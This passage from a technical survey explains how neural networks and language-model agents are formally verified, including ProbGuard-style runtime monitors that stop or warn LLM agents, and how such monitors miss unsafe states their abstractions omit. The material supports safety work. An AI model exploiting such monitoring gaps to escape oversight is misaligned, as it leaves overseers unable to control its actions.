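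Suppose the robot passes ten waypoints, and 2% of the network's "clear" predictions are wrong and lead to a collision. A controller that acts on every prediction has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of completing the journey safely, which is too low. If only 0.5% of the predictions that pass both checks are wrong, a controller that waits for such a prediction before moving raises that chance to 0.995¹⁰, or 95%. The journey takes longer, and engineers can use the method to choose how much delay to accept in return for greater safety. As before, the calculation assumes that errors at different waypoints are independent.

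Calinescu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of this robot and of a system that keeps the driver of a partly automated car attentive. They call the resulting controllers correct by construction, but the controllers are correct only with respect to the Markov model, so their reliability depends on the accuracy of the tables used to build them.

Developers can also build the perception model and the controller together. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), a verifier searches simulations for failures, and the method uses each failure to correct a simple model of the perception system and design a new controller. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to systems whose surroundings change during operation. When developers update the network, this method measures the network's errors again and uses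 them to compute a new controller.

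## Can a simpler model be checked in place of the network?

Extraction produces a small model of a network's decisions, whereas the error tables in the previous section model its mistakes. Engineers query the trained network, build a finite model that behaves like it, and run an ordinary model checker on that model. The check works as it did for the braking controller in the first section, but its value depends on how closely the model matches the network.

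### Learning an automaton

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item it updates a list of numbers, called its state, and a final layer turns the state into a decision. If the decision is yes or no, the network's natural finite counterpart is a deterministic finite automaton, a transition system in which each input leads from each state to exactly one next state, and every state is labelled "yes" or "no".

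Suppose the manufacturer replaces the hand-written braking controller with a recurrent network that reads the detector's reports, written o for "obstacle" and n for "nothing", and decides after each one whether to brake. L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, can build an automaton from such a network using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the network's decision on a single sequence, and the engineer answers it by running the network. An equivalence query returns a sequence on which a proposed automaton and the network differ, or confirms that there is none.

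L* starts with the shortest sequences. Say the network doesn't brake on the empty sequence, on o or on n. The first hypothesis is then an automaton with a single state that never brakes. The equivalence query returns oo, on which the network does brake. The empty sequence and o therefore can't lead to the same state, because one more o has a different effect after each. L* now uses two membership queries to sort each sequence:

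| Sequence | Brakes now? | Brakes after one more o? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no | A |
| n | no | no | A |
| o | no | yes | B |
| on | no | no | A |
| oo | yes | yes | C |
| oon | no | no | A |
| ooo | yes | yes | C |

Sequences with the same answers share a state, so the second hypothesis has three states. These are the modes Clear, Warn and Brake from the first version of the controller, and a model checker would find the same error as before.

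A membership query takes only one run of the network, but an equivalence query would require comparing the automaton with the network on all sequences, which is impossible. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate the equivalence query with a second model, which groups the network's internal states into regions, starting with a single region. The method explores the hypothesis and the regions side by side until two sequences end in the same region but in different states of the hypothesis. There must then be a continuation after which the hypothesis accepts one sequence and rejects the other, while the regions predict the same decision for both. The method runs the network on both extended sequences. If the hypothesis is wrong about one of them, that sequence is a counterexample for L*. Otherwise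 the region is too coarse, so the method splits it and restarts the comparison.

Every counterexample found this way is real, because it has been checked against the network. But when no conflicts remain, the hypothesis may still differ from the network, since both models can be wrong in the same way. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a guarantee of equivalence to future work.

On each of seven small languages often used as tests, the method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and for 36 of them the method extracted an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on. An older method, which splits the range of every internal number into two halves, often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

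The failures are at least as informative. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, but the automaton's accuracy on the training examples was close to chance, and the extraction never produced a usable one. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton. An engineer would learn that the network is faulty, but would have no model to check.

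### Probably approximately correct

Engineers can also answer an equivalence query by drawing sequences at random and accepting the automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. Random sampling is worse at finding disagreements. When Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses, it produced automata that were correct up to a nesting depth of 2 or 3, compared with 8 for their own method. The advantage of random sampling is that it gives a guarantee engineers can calculate.

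Suppose an automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of all inputs. A random input then shows agreement with a probability below 1 − ε, and m independent inputs all show agreement with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, the engineer needs

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so m is 299. If the network and the automaton agree on all 299 random sequences, the automaton is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). "Approximately" refers to the 1% of inputs on which the two may still differ, and "probably" to the 5% risk that a worse automaton passes the test by luck.

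The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network, which makes the method attractive for large networks, but it grows as the allowed error shrinks. An error of one in a million requires about three million samples. L* also tests a new hypothesis after every counterexample, and each test is another chance for a bad hypothesis to pass. A common remedy is to allow the first test half the total risk, the second a quarter, and so on. The tenth test then needs about 990 samples instead of 299.

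Even 1% can be a lot, because if each sample is a one-minute drive, the network may behave differently from the automaton once every 100 minutes. The guarantee also applies only to inputs from the distribution that supplied the samples. Suppose the braking network ignores any obstacle that appears after thirty reports of "nothing" in a row. An engineer who generates sequences by tossing a coin for each report will practically never see this error, but thirty such reports in a row are normal on an empty motorway.

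*On-the-Fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) applies the learning algorithm directly to the set of sequences that the network accepts and the property forbids, instead of extracting a model of the whole network. To answer a membership query, the tool runs the network on a sequence and checks it against the property. If the learned set isn't empty, it contains real violations, and its automaton describes what they have in common. This could help with the email network, where the errors might follow a simple pattern even though the complete behaviour doesn't.

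If the learned set is empty, the PAC guarantee limits how often the network violates the property. In the simplest case, the algorithm immediately proposes the empty set and finds no violation in 300 random sequences. This supports the same conclusion as 300 ordinary random tests, so the automaton is useful mainly when there are violations to find.

### Decision trees from learned policies

A controller trained by reinforcement learning is a policy, a function from the current state to an action. A decision tree can express a policy as a series of simple questions, such as "is the position greater than 0?", with an action at the end of each branch. Each branch assigns a single action to a region of states, so a solver can check the branches one at a time.

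*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a network's actions. VIPER first trains a tree on states that the network visits, but the tree's small mistakes take the system into states missing from that data. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the system, records the states it reaches, adds them to the data with the actions the network would have taken, and trains a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the total reward, because copying errors matter little where all actions are equally good.

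The resulting trees performed as well as the original networks on the tasks in the study. One provably never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and another provably stabilises a pole on a moving cart. In these tasks, a few numbers represent the state. A tree that branched on single pixels of a camera image would have to be enormous, and VIPER doesn't solve that problem.

Such a proof can take just two lines of arithmetic. Suppose a cart moves along a rail from −1 to 1 by the rule x' = x + u, and the tree pushes it left (u = −0.5) if x is greater than 0 and right (u = 0.5) otherwise. From either half of the rail, the cart moves to a position between −0.5 and 0.5, so the rail is an inductive invariant.

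### Deploying the tree or the network

If the manufacturer installs the tree in the cart, the proof covers the component that makes the decisions. If the tree copied the network badly, the cart may perform worse, but the proof still holds because it does not depend on the network.

If the manufacturer checks the tree but installs the network, the proof applies to the network only where the two agree. Suppose the network makes the same decisions as the tree except between 0.90 and 0.91, where it pushes right. A cart at 0.90 would then move to 1.4 and crash. This interval is half a percent of the rail, so a test with 300 random positions would miss it more than a fifth of the time.

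Repeated decisions make this worse. If the network and the tree disagree on 1% of decisions, and disagreements are independent, they agree on every decision in only 37% of 100-decision runs. After the first disagreement, the system may also enter states where nobody has compared the two.

Proving that the network stays close to the simpler model over the whole input range would close this gap. Suppose a network verifier shows that the network's push never differs from the tree's by more than 0.5. The tree always brings the cart to a position between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network brings it to one between −1 and 1, which is still on the rail. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak contributed a benchmark of this kind to VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues report that the pair approximated a controller for a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear models, and that each task is to prove that the network's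 output stays within a margin of the linear model for its region. The check is feasible because the network, which includes an image generator, has only four inputs. If a verifier can't handle a network directly, engineers can only check on samples that it stays close to the simpler model.

### How far direct proofs reach for transformers

Large language models are among those networks. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, contrasts the networks in VNN-COMP, which have up to a few million parameters, with language models, which can have hundreds of billions. The VNN-COMP figure is too low for 2025, when the largest network had 138 million parameters, but a language model with 200 billion is still about 1,400 times larger. Even this comparison overstates what verifiers can do, since some of the tasks for the largest network let only a single pixel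 vary.

Language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention sets how strongly each part of the input affects every other part. Attention multiplies values that depend on the same input, which makes bounds loose. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, so is 1 − x, and interval bounds therefore allow their product to be as large as 1, although it never exceeds 0.25. A transformer repeats such multiplications in every layer, and the errors in the bounds accumulate.

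*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents an early verifier for transformers. It handles small classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, and bounds how much the decision can change when the numbers representing one or two words vary slightly. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two and three layers. Their proposers replaced one of the usual steps between layers with a simpler one, and gave the tools 100 images per network and 100 seconds per image. The networks in the competition's sentence benchmark have about 4,000 parameters and receive each sentence as 30 numbers. The proofs don't cover the step that turns words into those numbers.

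Even with a larger computer, we would still have to decide what to prove. Local robustness requires a model's label to stay the same when its input changes slightly, but generated text has no such label. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest requiring similar texts for similar prompts instead. That requires a formal definition of "similar", and two prompts that differ only by the word "not" should get very different answers.

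*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses knowledge of transformers' internals to shorten proofs of their accuracy. The paper studies small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. The obvious proof runs the model on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four entries per list, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs, and each additional entry multiplies the number of runs by 64.

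The weights suggest a simpler description of the model, in which attention concentrates on the largest number and later steps copy it to the output. A proof can use this description without assuming it is correct. For each pair of numbers, the proof checks how much more attention the model gives the larger one, then bounds how much the rest of the model could distort the output in the worst case. Wherever the extra attention outweighs the worst-case distortion, the model must be right. There are only 64², or 4,096, pairs, so the proof is far shorter than one that runs the model on every list.

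The result is a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy, which may be well below the true value. In the study, shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, and a more faithful description of the mechanism improved the bound for a proof of the same length. The main obstacle to applying the method to larger models was the small, patternless errors left over in the weights. A proof must allow for these errors all adding up in the worst direction, even though they largely cancel in practice. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a large language model does.

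### Building the complete model of a policy

Engineers can also treat the network as a black box and check its decisions in a finite environment. The environment is a Markov decision process, which lists the available actions in each state and the probability of every result. Once a policy fixes the action in each state, the process becomes a Markov chain. The tool COOL-MC builds this chain for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Starting from the initial state, it runs the policy to get an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each of them. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes the probability of a bad event.

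This differs from learning an automaton or a tree because the tool queries the policy in every state that the system can reach. The model therefore matches the policy, with no sampling error. If the environment model is right, the result is exact.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC to language models. Their tool describes the current state in a prompt, sends it to the model and translates the reply into an action. They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. They tested five small open models on three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, a walker on a frozen lake must not slip into a hole, and a stock trader must not go bankrupt. These are the computed probabilities of failure:

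| Policy | Taxi | Frozen lake | Stock trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Mistral's policy for the frozen lake never reaches the goal, so it is useless even though its result looks excellent and the proof is correct. The lake is a four-by-four grid with the goal six moves from the start, but the policy's Markov chain has only four states, too few to contain a path to the goal. A policy that chooses "up" in every state would produce exactly the reported four states and ten transitions, because the walker would slide back and forth along the top edge forever.

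The other models fell into the water almost every time, but they were small even in 2025, and current models might do far better. The method itself has longer-lasting limits. The policy must not depend on earlier states, the environment must have a manageable number of states, and the result covers only one prompt wording and one seed. Replies are also slow. DeepSeek-R1 needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake, probably because it writes out its reasoning before each answer.

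### Language-model agents as Markov chains

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a robot arm and reading the results. No one can list all its states, because its next action may depend on everything it has read so far. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how researchers still model agents as transition systems. Each state records a few facts about the task, the memory and the tools used so far, with labels such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded", and the agent's actions are the transitions between them.

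*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) learns such a model from recorded runs and uses it to warn of danger in advance. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The tool counts how often each state follows another. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so this transition gets a probability of about 17%.

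PRISM then computes, for each state, the probability that the robot stays safe from there on. While the robot works, ProbGuard looks up its current state. If the probability of staying safe is below a threshold, it either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulated households with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
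|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents nearly all unsafe runs, but mostly by keeping the task from being completed. Warnings are the better compromise, but they rely on the language model responding sensibly, and one run in seven was still unsafe with them.

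Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven scenarios, ProbGuard always gave a warning before the car broke a traffic rule or crashed. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on the safe runs they collected, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, the shortest being too late to act on. At 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so an alarm at this setting does not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

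The PAC calculation also applies to the probabilities in the chain. For an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, the driving models would need between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs, and the household models between 530 and about 100,000. Wang and colleagues used 30 for each. They acknowledge that this is too few for a formal guarantee, and present the tests as evidence that the monitor is useful in practice. For the household robot, the tool adds one imaginary observation to every physically possible transition, so that an event missing from the data still gets a small probability. The driving models leave this out because it would make the required number of runs impractically large. As a result, they treat any transition that never occurred in the recordings as impossible.

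### States that the abstraction leaves out

More recordings can't correct a model whose states omit a fact that determines the outcome. Suppose the household robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. It always returns in time if its instructions still mention the stove, but never does if a long conversation has pushed the stove out of the text that the language model can read. The second case makes up 8% of the recordings, and the three facts are the same in both cases. The chain therefore gives both a 92% chance of staying safe, even with a million recordings. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard gives no warning even when the robot is certain to cause a fire.

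Wang and colleagues acknowledge this objection. Their guarantee limits the error from having few recordings but does not cover an unsuitable choice of states. The assumption that only the current state matters is more doubtful for agents than for the carts and aircraft in earlier sections, because a language model reads its whole history.

Engineers can at least test it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a tool that groups the steps of recorded runs into states automatically and fits a chain in which every run ends in success or failure. In the simplest such chain, an agent has a single working state. At every step it succeeds with probability 0.2, fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues. Its chance of eventual success is 0.2/0.3, or 67%, and its chance of success within d steps is

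(2/3)(1 − 0.7ᵈ),

which gives 44% for three steps. The same chain explains why published success rates for agents can look contradictory. Over three independent attempts, this agent succeeds at least once with a probability of 96% and every time with a probability of 30%.

TraceToChain checks whether the chain fits before anyone uses these numbers. One test compares it with a chain in which the next step also depends on the previous state. If that chain predicts the recordings clearly better, the simple chain has left something out. This test might expose the forgetful robot if the step before it left the kitchen contained a clue, but not if the cause lay fifty steps back. A second test compares the predicted times to success with those in recordings not used for fitting. On seven sets of simulated runs, the predicted and observed success rates differed by at most 5.3 percentage points, and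 the test found no significant difference in any set. Passing means only that the data reveal no misfit. Testing on recordings from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two widely used tests of agents for programming and customer service, is left for later work.

Someone still has to choose the features used to build the states. For ProbGuard, experts write them by hand, in 200 to 250 lines of code for each of the two applications. *ATLAS* (2026) gives this task to a language model, which guides the abstraction of the recorded runs before an algorithm learns a probabilistic automaton from them. The aim is to supply agents with the models that model-driven engineering needs for monitoring, auditing and formal analysis. Using a language model saves labour, but the reliability of the learned automaton also depends on a component that nobody has verified.

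The survey also describes a method that needs no recordings. Engineers model the program around the language model and assume the language model can give any reply at any time, just as the first section's controller model allowed any sequence of reports. AgentProof, one of the tools the survey covers, translates a safety rule into a small automaton and combines it with a graph of the agent's workflow. For example, a rule might allow a customer-service agent to pay a refund only after it has checked the customer's identity. If every path through the workflow graph to the payment step passes through the identity check, the rule holds whatever the language model writes, even after developers replace it with a newer model. But the program itself has to enforce that order, and the proof doesn't cover decisions the program leaves to the language model, such as whether the customer deserves a refund.

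## Can verification show that a network's decisions are fair?

Networks also make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. To prove that these decisions are fair, a verifier needs a formal definition of fairness, and most definitions in use fall into two families.

Individual fairness requires that people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get the same decision. If x stands for everything else the network knows about a person, and a and a′ are two values of the attribute, the requirement is

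for every x, a and a′: f(x, a) = f(x, a′).

Group fairness compares rates. In *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues state one version for hiring, which requires the selection rate of a minority to be nearly as high as everyone else's:

P(selected | minority) / P(selected | others) > 1 − ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Another version compares only qualified applicants.

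Individual fairness and group fairness need different verifiers. One pair of people is enough to disprove individual fairness, so the verifier has to compare two runs of the network, but it doesn't need probabilities. Group fairness depends on how common each kind of applicant is, so its verifier needs a probability distribution over people.

### A rule for approving loans

Suppose a lender's network has learned to approve an application if

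x + 0.3a − 1 ≥ 0.

Here x is a number between 0 and 2 that summarises the applicant's finances, and a is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. An applicant with x = 0.8 scores 0.1 if a is 1 and −0.2 if a is 0. Applicants with a = 1 need an x of at least 0.7, while those with a = 0 need at least 1, so a changes the decision for all x from 0.7 up to 1. If x is uniform on [0, 2], this affects 0.3/2, or 15%, of applicants.

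If x is uniform within each group too, the rule approves 65% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. The ratio of these rates is 0.77, so the rule also fails the group test with a tolerance of 0.1.

A different rule could pass the group test and be much worse for individuals. Suppose the network approves members of group 1 if x is at least 1 and members of group 0 if x is below 1. It approves half of each group, but every decision depends on a.

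The obvious repair is to delete a from the original rule and approve everyone with an x of at least 1. The decision then can't depend directly on a, which is clear without a verifier. But x can still be correlated with group membership. Suppose 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0 have an x of at least 1. The repaired rule approves the two groups at those rates. If everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0 had an x of at least 1, the rule would approve only group 1 and still be individually fair.

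An input that carries information about a protected attribute is a proxy for it. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a postcode standing in for race and a first name for gender. Its method can find decisions that depend on the postcode if the user declares the postcode sensitive, but somebody has to suspect it first. The definition also can't settle whether using a proxy is unfair, because some inputs that differ between groups, such as income, may be legitimate grounds for refusing a loan.

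Urban and colleagues describe individual fairness as stronger than group fairness because it covers every pair of people. The repaired loan rule is a counterexample, and so is a hiring program that Albarghouthi and colleagues use as an illustration.

### Computing the rates of two groups

The hiring program never reads an applicant's ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose score, years of experience minus the college's rank, is above −5. An applicant with ten years of experience is hired if their college is ranked 14th (a score of −4) but not if it is ranked 19th (a score of −9).

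Those five places matter because the proof has a second input, a population model. This small program generates random applicants and adds five places to the college rank of every member of the minority. Albarghouthi and colleagues' tool FairSquare combines it with the hiring program into one formula, which describes a region in the space of all possible applicants. The probability that the hiring program hires a member of the minority is the volume of such a region, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is.

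The region can have an awkward shape, so FairSquare fills it with boxes that don't overlap, whose weighted volumes are easy to compute. Their total gives a lower limit for the probability. FairSquare also computes upper limits, and refines both until the whole range for the ratio lies on one side of 0.9. For the hiring program, FairSquare proved that the ratio was too low. When Albarghouthi and colleagues multiplied experience by five in the formula, so that college rank counted for much less, it proved that the program was fair.

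The verdict is exact for this population model, but a different one could change it. If the minority's colleges ranked no lower than anyone else's, the original program would pass unchanged.

Computing volumes also takes a lot of processing. According to Urban and colleagues, FairSquare had only handled neural networks with at most three inputs and two hidden neurons. Sampling avoids this limit because it only requires running the network. In the loan example, suppose an engineer draws 1,000 random applicants from each group and finds approval rates of 65% and 50%. Each rate is uncertain by about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the ratio lies between about 0.69 and 0.86, which is below 0.9.

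*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), by Osbert Bastani and colleagues, presents VeriFair, a tool of this kind. They concede that FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory, because FairSquare never gives a wrong answer, but they set VeriFair's error parameters so small that the difference had essentially no effect on its answers. For group fairness, the population model is usually a rough estimate anyway, so a tiny, known risk of error seems reasonable in exchange for being able to check larger networks.

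### Comparing two runs

To check individual fairness, a verifier can compare two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same x but different values of a, and the verifier searches for an x on which their decisions differ. Checking a single applicant takes only two runs, but covering all applicants is difficult.

Urban and colleagues avoid the second copy by working backwards from the decisions. Their tool, Libra, computes the set of inputs that lead to each decision, then drops the protected attribute from both sets and looks for an overlap. In the loan example, the approved applicants satisfy x + 0.3a ≥ 1. Dropping a leaves every x from 0.7 upwards in the approved set, since 0.7 is enough when a = 1, and every x below 1 in the refused set. The sets overlap from 0.7 up to 1, where the attribute changes the decision.

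For a network, the backward step is slow because every ReLU may double the number of cases. Libra therefore starts with a fast forward pass, which divides the inputs other than *a* into boxes until few ReLUs in each box have an unknown phase. Boxes in which the network always makes the same decision are fair and need no backward step.

Urban and colleagues tested Libra on data with a known amount of bias. They made German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applicants, fair by copying the records of one age group for all the others. In a second version, they gave bad credit scores to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than 1,000 euros. They trained eight networks with 20 hidden neurons on each version. For requests above 1,000 euros, the median network trained on the biased data made decisions that depended on age in 23.4% of the input space.

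The networks trained on the fair data made decisions that depended on age in 6.7% of the input space. No two records in that data differed only in age and outcome, so Urban and colleagues conclude that the dependence must have come from training. Fair records give the right answers only for the inputs they contain, and a network can behave differently on the inputs in between, so it still needs to be checked even when its training data are fair.

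The share of inputs Libra can check depends on the size of the network and even more on the size of the input space. Within 13 hours per network, it covered 99.9% of the input space for a network with 20 hidden neurons, 61% with 80 and 24% with 320. With 1,280, it ran out of time. But when Urban and colleagues limited the check to white, single, blue-collar employees who worked for private firms and were no older than about 53, Libra covered 99.9% of this much smaller space in about seven minutes, even for the largest network.

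### Networks that fail and regions that pass

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) gave the two-copy question to a general solver. They collected 25 networks trained on three public data sets, including 16 networks from Kaggle, a website where programmers share models. Given 30 hours per network, the solver on its own decided only one. Their tool, Fairify, divides the inputs into regions and removes all neurons that provably stay inactive in a region, which leaves a smaller network for the solver. It decided 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each. All 19 had counterexamples, and none of the 25 was proved fair.

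If a region is still too hard to verify, Fairify also removes neurons that were inactive in simulations but might activate on other inputs. That changes the network, so the proof no longer covers the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest installing the reduced network instead, as a manufacturer might replace a network with a decision tree that copies it.

With so many failures, a yes-or-no verdict gives developers little information. It labels two German Credit networks unfair, although Fairify found violations in two of 201 regions on one and in 195 on the other. Fairify proved the remaining regions fair, 199 on the first network and six on the second.

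Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, therefore compute how much of the input space is fair. Their tool bounds the outputs for both values of a over the same range of x. If both ranges of outputs lead to the same decision, the region is provably fair. If they lead to opposite decisions, it is provably unfair for everyone in it. Otherwise the tool cuts the region in half, as in branch and bound. On the loan rule, three cuts give these results:

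| x | Score if a = 0 | Score if a = 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.7 to −0.2 | fair, both refused |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.5 to −0.25 | −0.2 to 0.05 | undecided |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.25 to 0 | 0.05 to 0.3 | unfair |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 1.3 | fair, both approved |

The tool has proved that the rule is fair for at least 75% of applicants and unfair for at least 12.5%, leaving aside the point x = 1. Further cuts would bring these lower bounds as close as desired to the true values of 85% and 15%.

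Kim and colleagues tested Fairify's 25 networks and seven of their own. Their seven use data on defendants scored by COMPAS, commercial software that American judges and parole officers use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

| Data | Protected attribute | Networks | Most hidden neurons | Share of inputs proved fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8 | 300 | 84–96% |
| German Credit | age | 5 | 124 | 33–99.8% |
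| Adult (income) | gender | 12 | 200 | 19–91% |
| COMPAS | race | 7 | 10,000 | 97–98% |

The tool found counterexamples in all 32 networks, while Fairify found them in 20. The tool usually took less than a minute and never more than about eight minutes.

The network with 10,000 neurons is a weaker sign of progress than it seems. In all seven COMPAS networks, each counterexample accounts for 0.16% of the input space, which suggests that the space contains only about 625 pairs of people. An engineer could have run the network on every pair. The German Credit data has hundreds of trillions of possible applicants, too many to test this way, and the largest network used on it had 124 neurons.

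A high share does not make a network useful either. The two German Credit networks with the highest shares, both above 99%, are also the least accurate of the five, at 69% and 71%. About 70% of the people in this data set are good credit risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate as these two and perfectly fair to individuals.

The shares also give every possible applicant equal weight. Real applicants are distributed differently. If half of the lender's applicants had an x between 0.7 and 1, the attribute would change the decision for half of them, not 15%. Kim and colleagues note that their method could use a realistic distribution instead. It would then need a population model, as FairSquare does.

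### Only confident decisions

The definition so far requires both people to have exactly the same x. Biswas and Rajan also check a stricter version, in which the other attributes may differ slightly, for example by five years of age. This version catches a network that treats a woman of 40 differently from a man of 41. But on inputs that vary continuously, hardly any useful network can pass, because there are similar people on either side of the boundary between yes and no. Even the repaired loan rule, which ignores a, refuses a member of group 0 with an x of 0.95 and approves a member of group 1 with an x of 1.05.

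*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) exempts decisions close to the decision boundary from the fairness requirement. The method uses the network's confidence, which is the highest probability the network assigns to any possible decision. If the network decides about one person with a confidence above a threshold κ, everyone who is similar but has a different protected attribute must get the same decision. The method builds the two-copy network and passes it to Marabou, an existing verifier. Marabou can't handle the exponential function in the last step, which turns scores into probabilities, so the method replaces that function with straight segments and accounts for the error.

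In the original loan example, let the confidence be the sigmoid of ten times the score's distance from zero. For x = 0.8, the network approves a member of group 1 with 73% confidence and refuses a member of group 0 with 88% confidence. No decision that depends on *a* has confidence above 95.3%, so the rule is fair for any higher confidence threshold.

However, an engineer can change the confidence without changing any decision. If the factor is 1 instead of 10, the network is never more than 79% confident. With a threshold of 80%, the property then holds only because no decision reaches the threshold. Athavale and colleagues mention this problem and reply that nobody should want an accurate network with such low confidence. That is reasonable if somebody also checks how well the confidence matches the accuracy, which the proof does not do.

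Athavale and colleagues used networks with up to 50 neurons. For the one trained on German Credit, they proved fairness with respect to gender and age in about ten seconds each, with a confidence threshold of 0.5. Since this network chooses between two decisions, its confidence is always at least 0.5, so the threshold excludes practically nothing. The result is one of the few proofs of individual fairness for a whole network. Kim and colleagues found counterexamples for age in all their German Credit networks, but those were different networks, and Athavale and colleagues had selected the relevant attributes before training theirs.

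The network trained on COMPAS data did much worse. It had counterexamples for gender at every threshold. For ethnicity, the proof succeeded only with a threshold of 0.999 and took almost three hours. At 0.99 the verifier reported a violation, but when Athavale and colleagues ran the network on that counterexample, the real confidence was 0.969. Whether there are violations at confidences between 0.969 and 0.999 remains unknown. The network can therefore be 96.9% confident about a defendant and still decide differently for another ethnicity, so the violations are not limited to borderline decisions.

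### Making networks fair enough to prove

Since verifiers mostly find violations, some recent research tries to produce networks that pass verification. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) cites a result in which 19 networks were falsified, six were undecided and none were verified, and argues that verification does not make a network fairer. It therefore builds the certificate of individual fairness into training. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) repairs networks after training and aims for a guarantee that is certain, not just probable.

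A lender can satisfy the strict definition without such methods by simply entering a = 0 for every applicant, so that the network's decisions no longer depend on the attribute. Training or repair is worthwhile only if it achieves something more, such as better accuracy or the stricter version of fairness for people who are merely similar. Urban and colleagues point out that a network may need the attribute for a legitimate purpose, for example if a lender is allowed to consider age above a certain limit. None of these methods removes the influence of a proxy that nobody has declared sensitive.

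### Group criteria that exclude each other

Group fairness criteria account for proxies because they compare results across groups, whatever caused those results. But there are several such criteria, and a network usually can't satisfy all of them at once. Alexandra Chouldechova and, independently, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published proofs of versions of this result in 2016.

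Take a group in which a share p of the applicants would repay a loan. This share is the group's base rate. The network approves a share T of those who would repay and a share F of those who wouldn't. Among the people it approves, the share who repay is

V = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Dividing V by 1 − V gives

V / (1 − V) = p / (1 − p) × T / F.

Suppose two groups have the same T and F, so the network is as accurate for reliable applicants in one group as in the other, and likewise for unreliable applicants. If the groups' base rates p differ, V differs too, so approved applicants in one group are more likely to repay than those in the other. The exceptions are networks that never approve anyone who wouldn't repay (F = 0) or never approve anyone who would (T = 0).

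Requiring equal approval rates creates a further conflict. If a share p of a group's applicants are reliable, and the network approves reliable applicants at rate T and unreliable ones at rate F, the group's approval rate is pT + (1 − p)F. When two groups have the same T and F but different p, their approval rates are equal only if T equals F. The network would then approve unreliable applicants as often as reliable ones, which makes it useless for screening applicants.

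The conflict can be large. Here each group has 100 applicants, T is 80% and F is 20%:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
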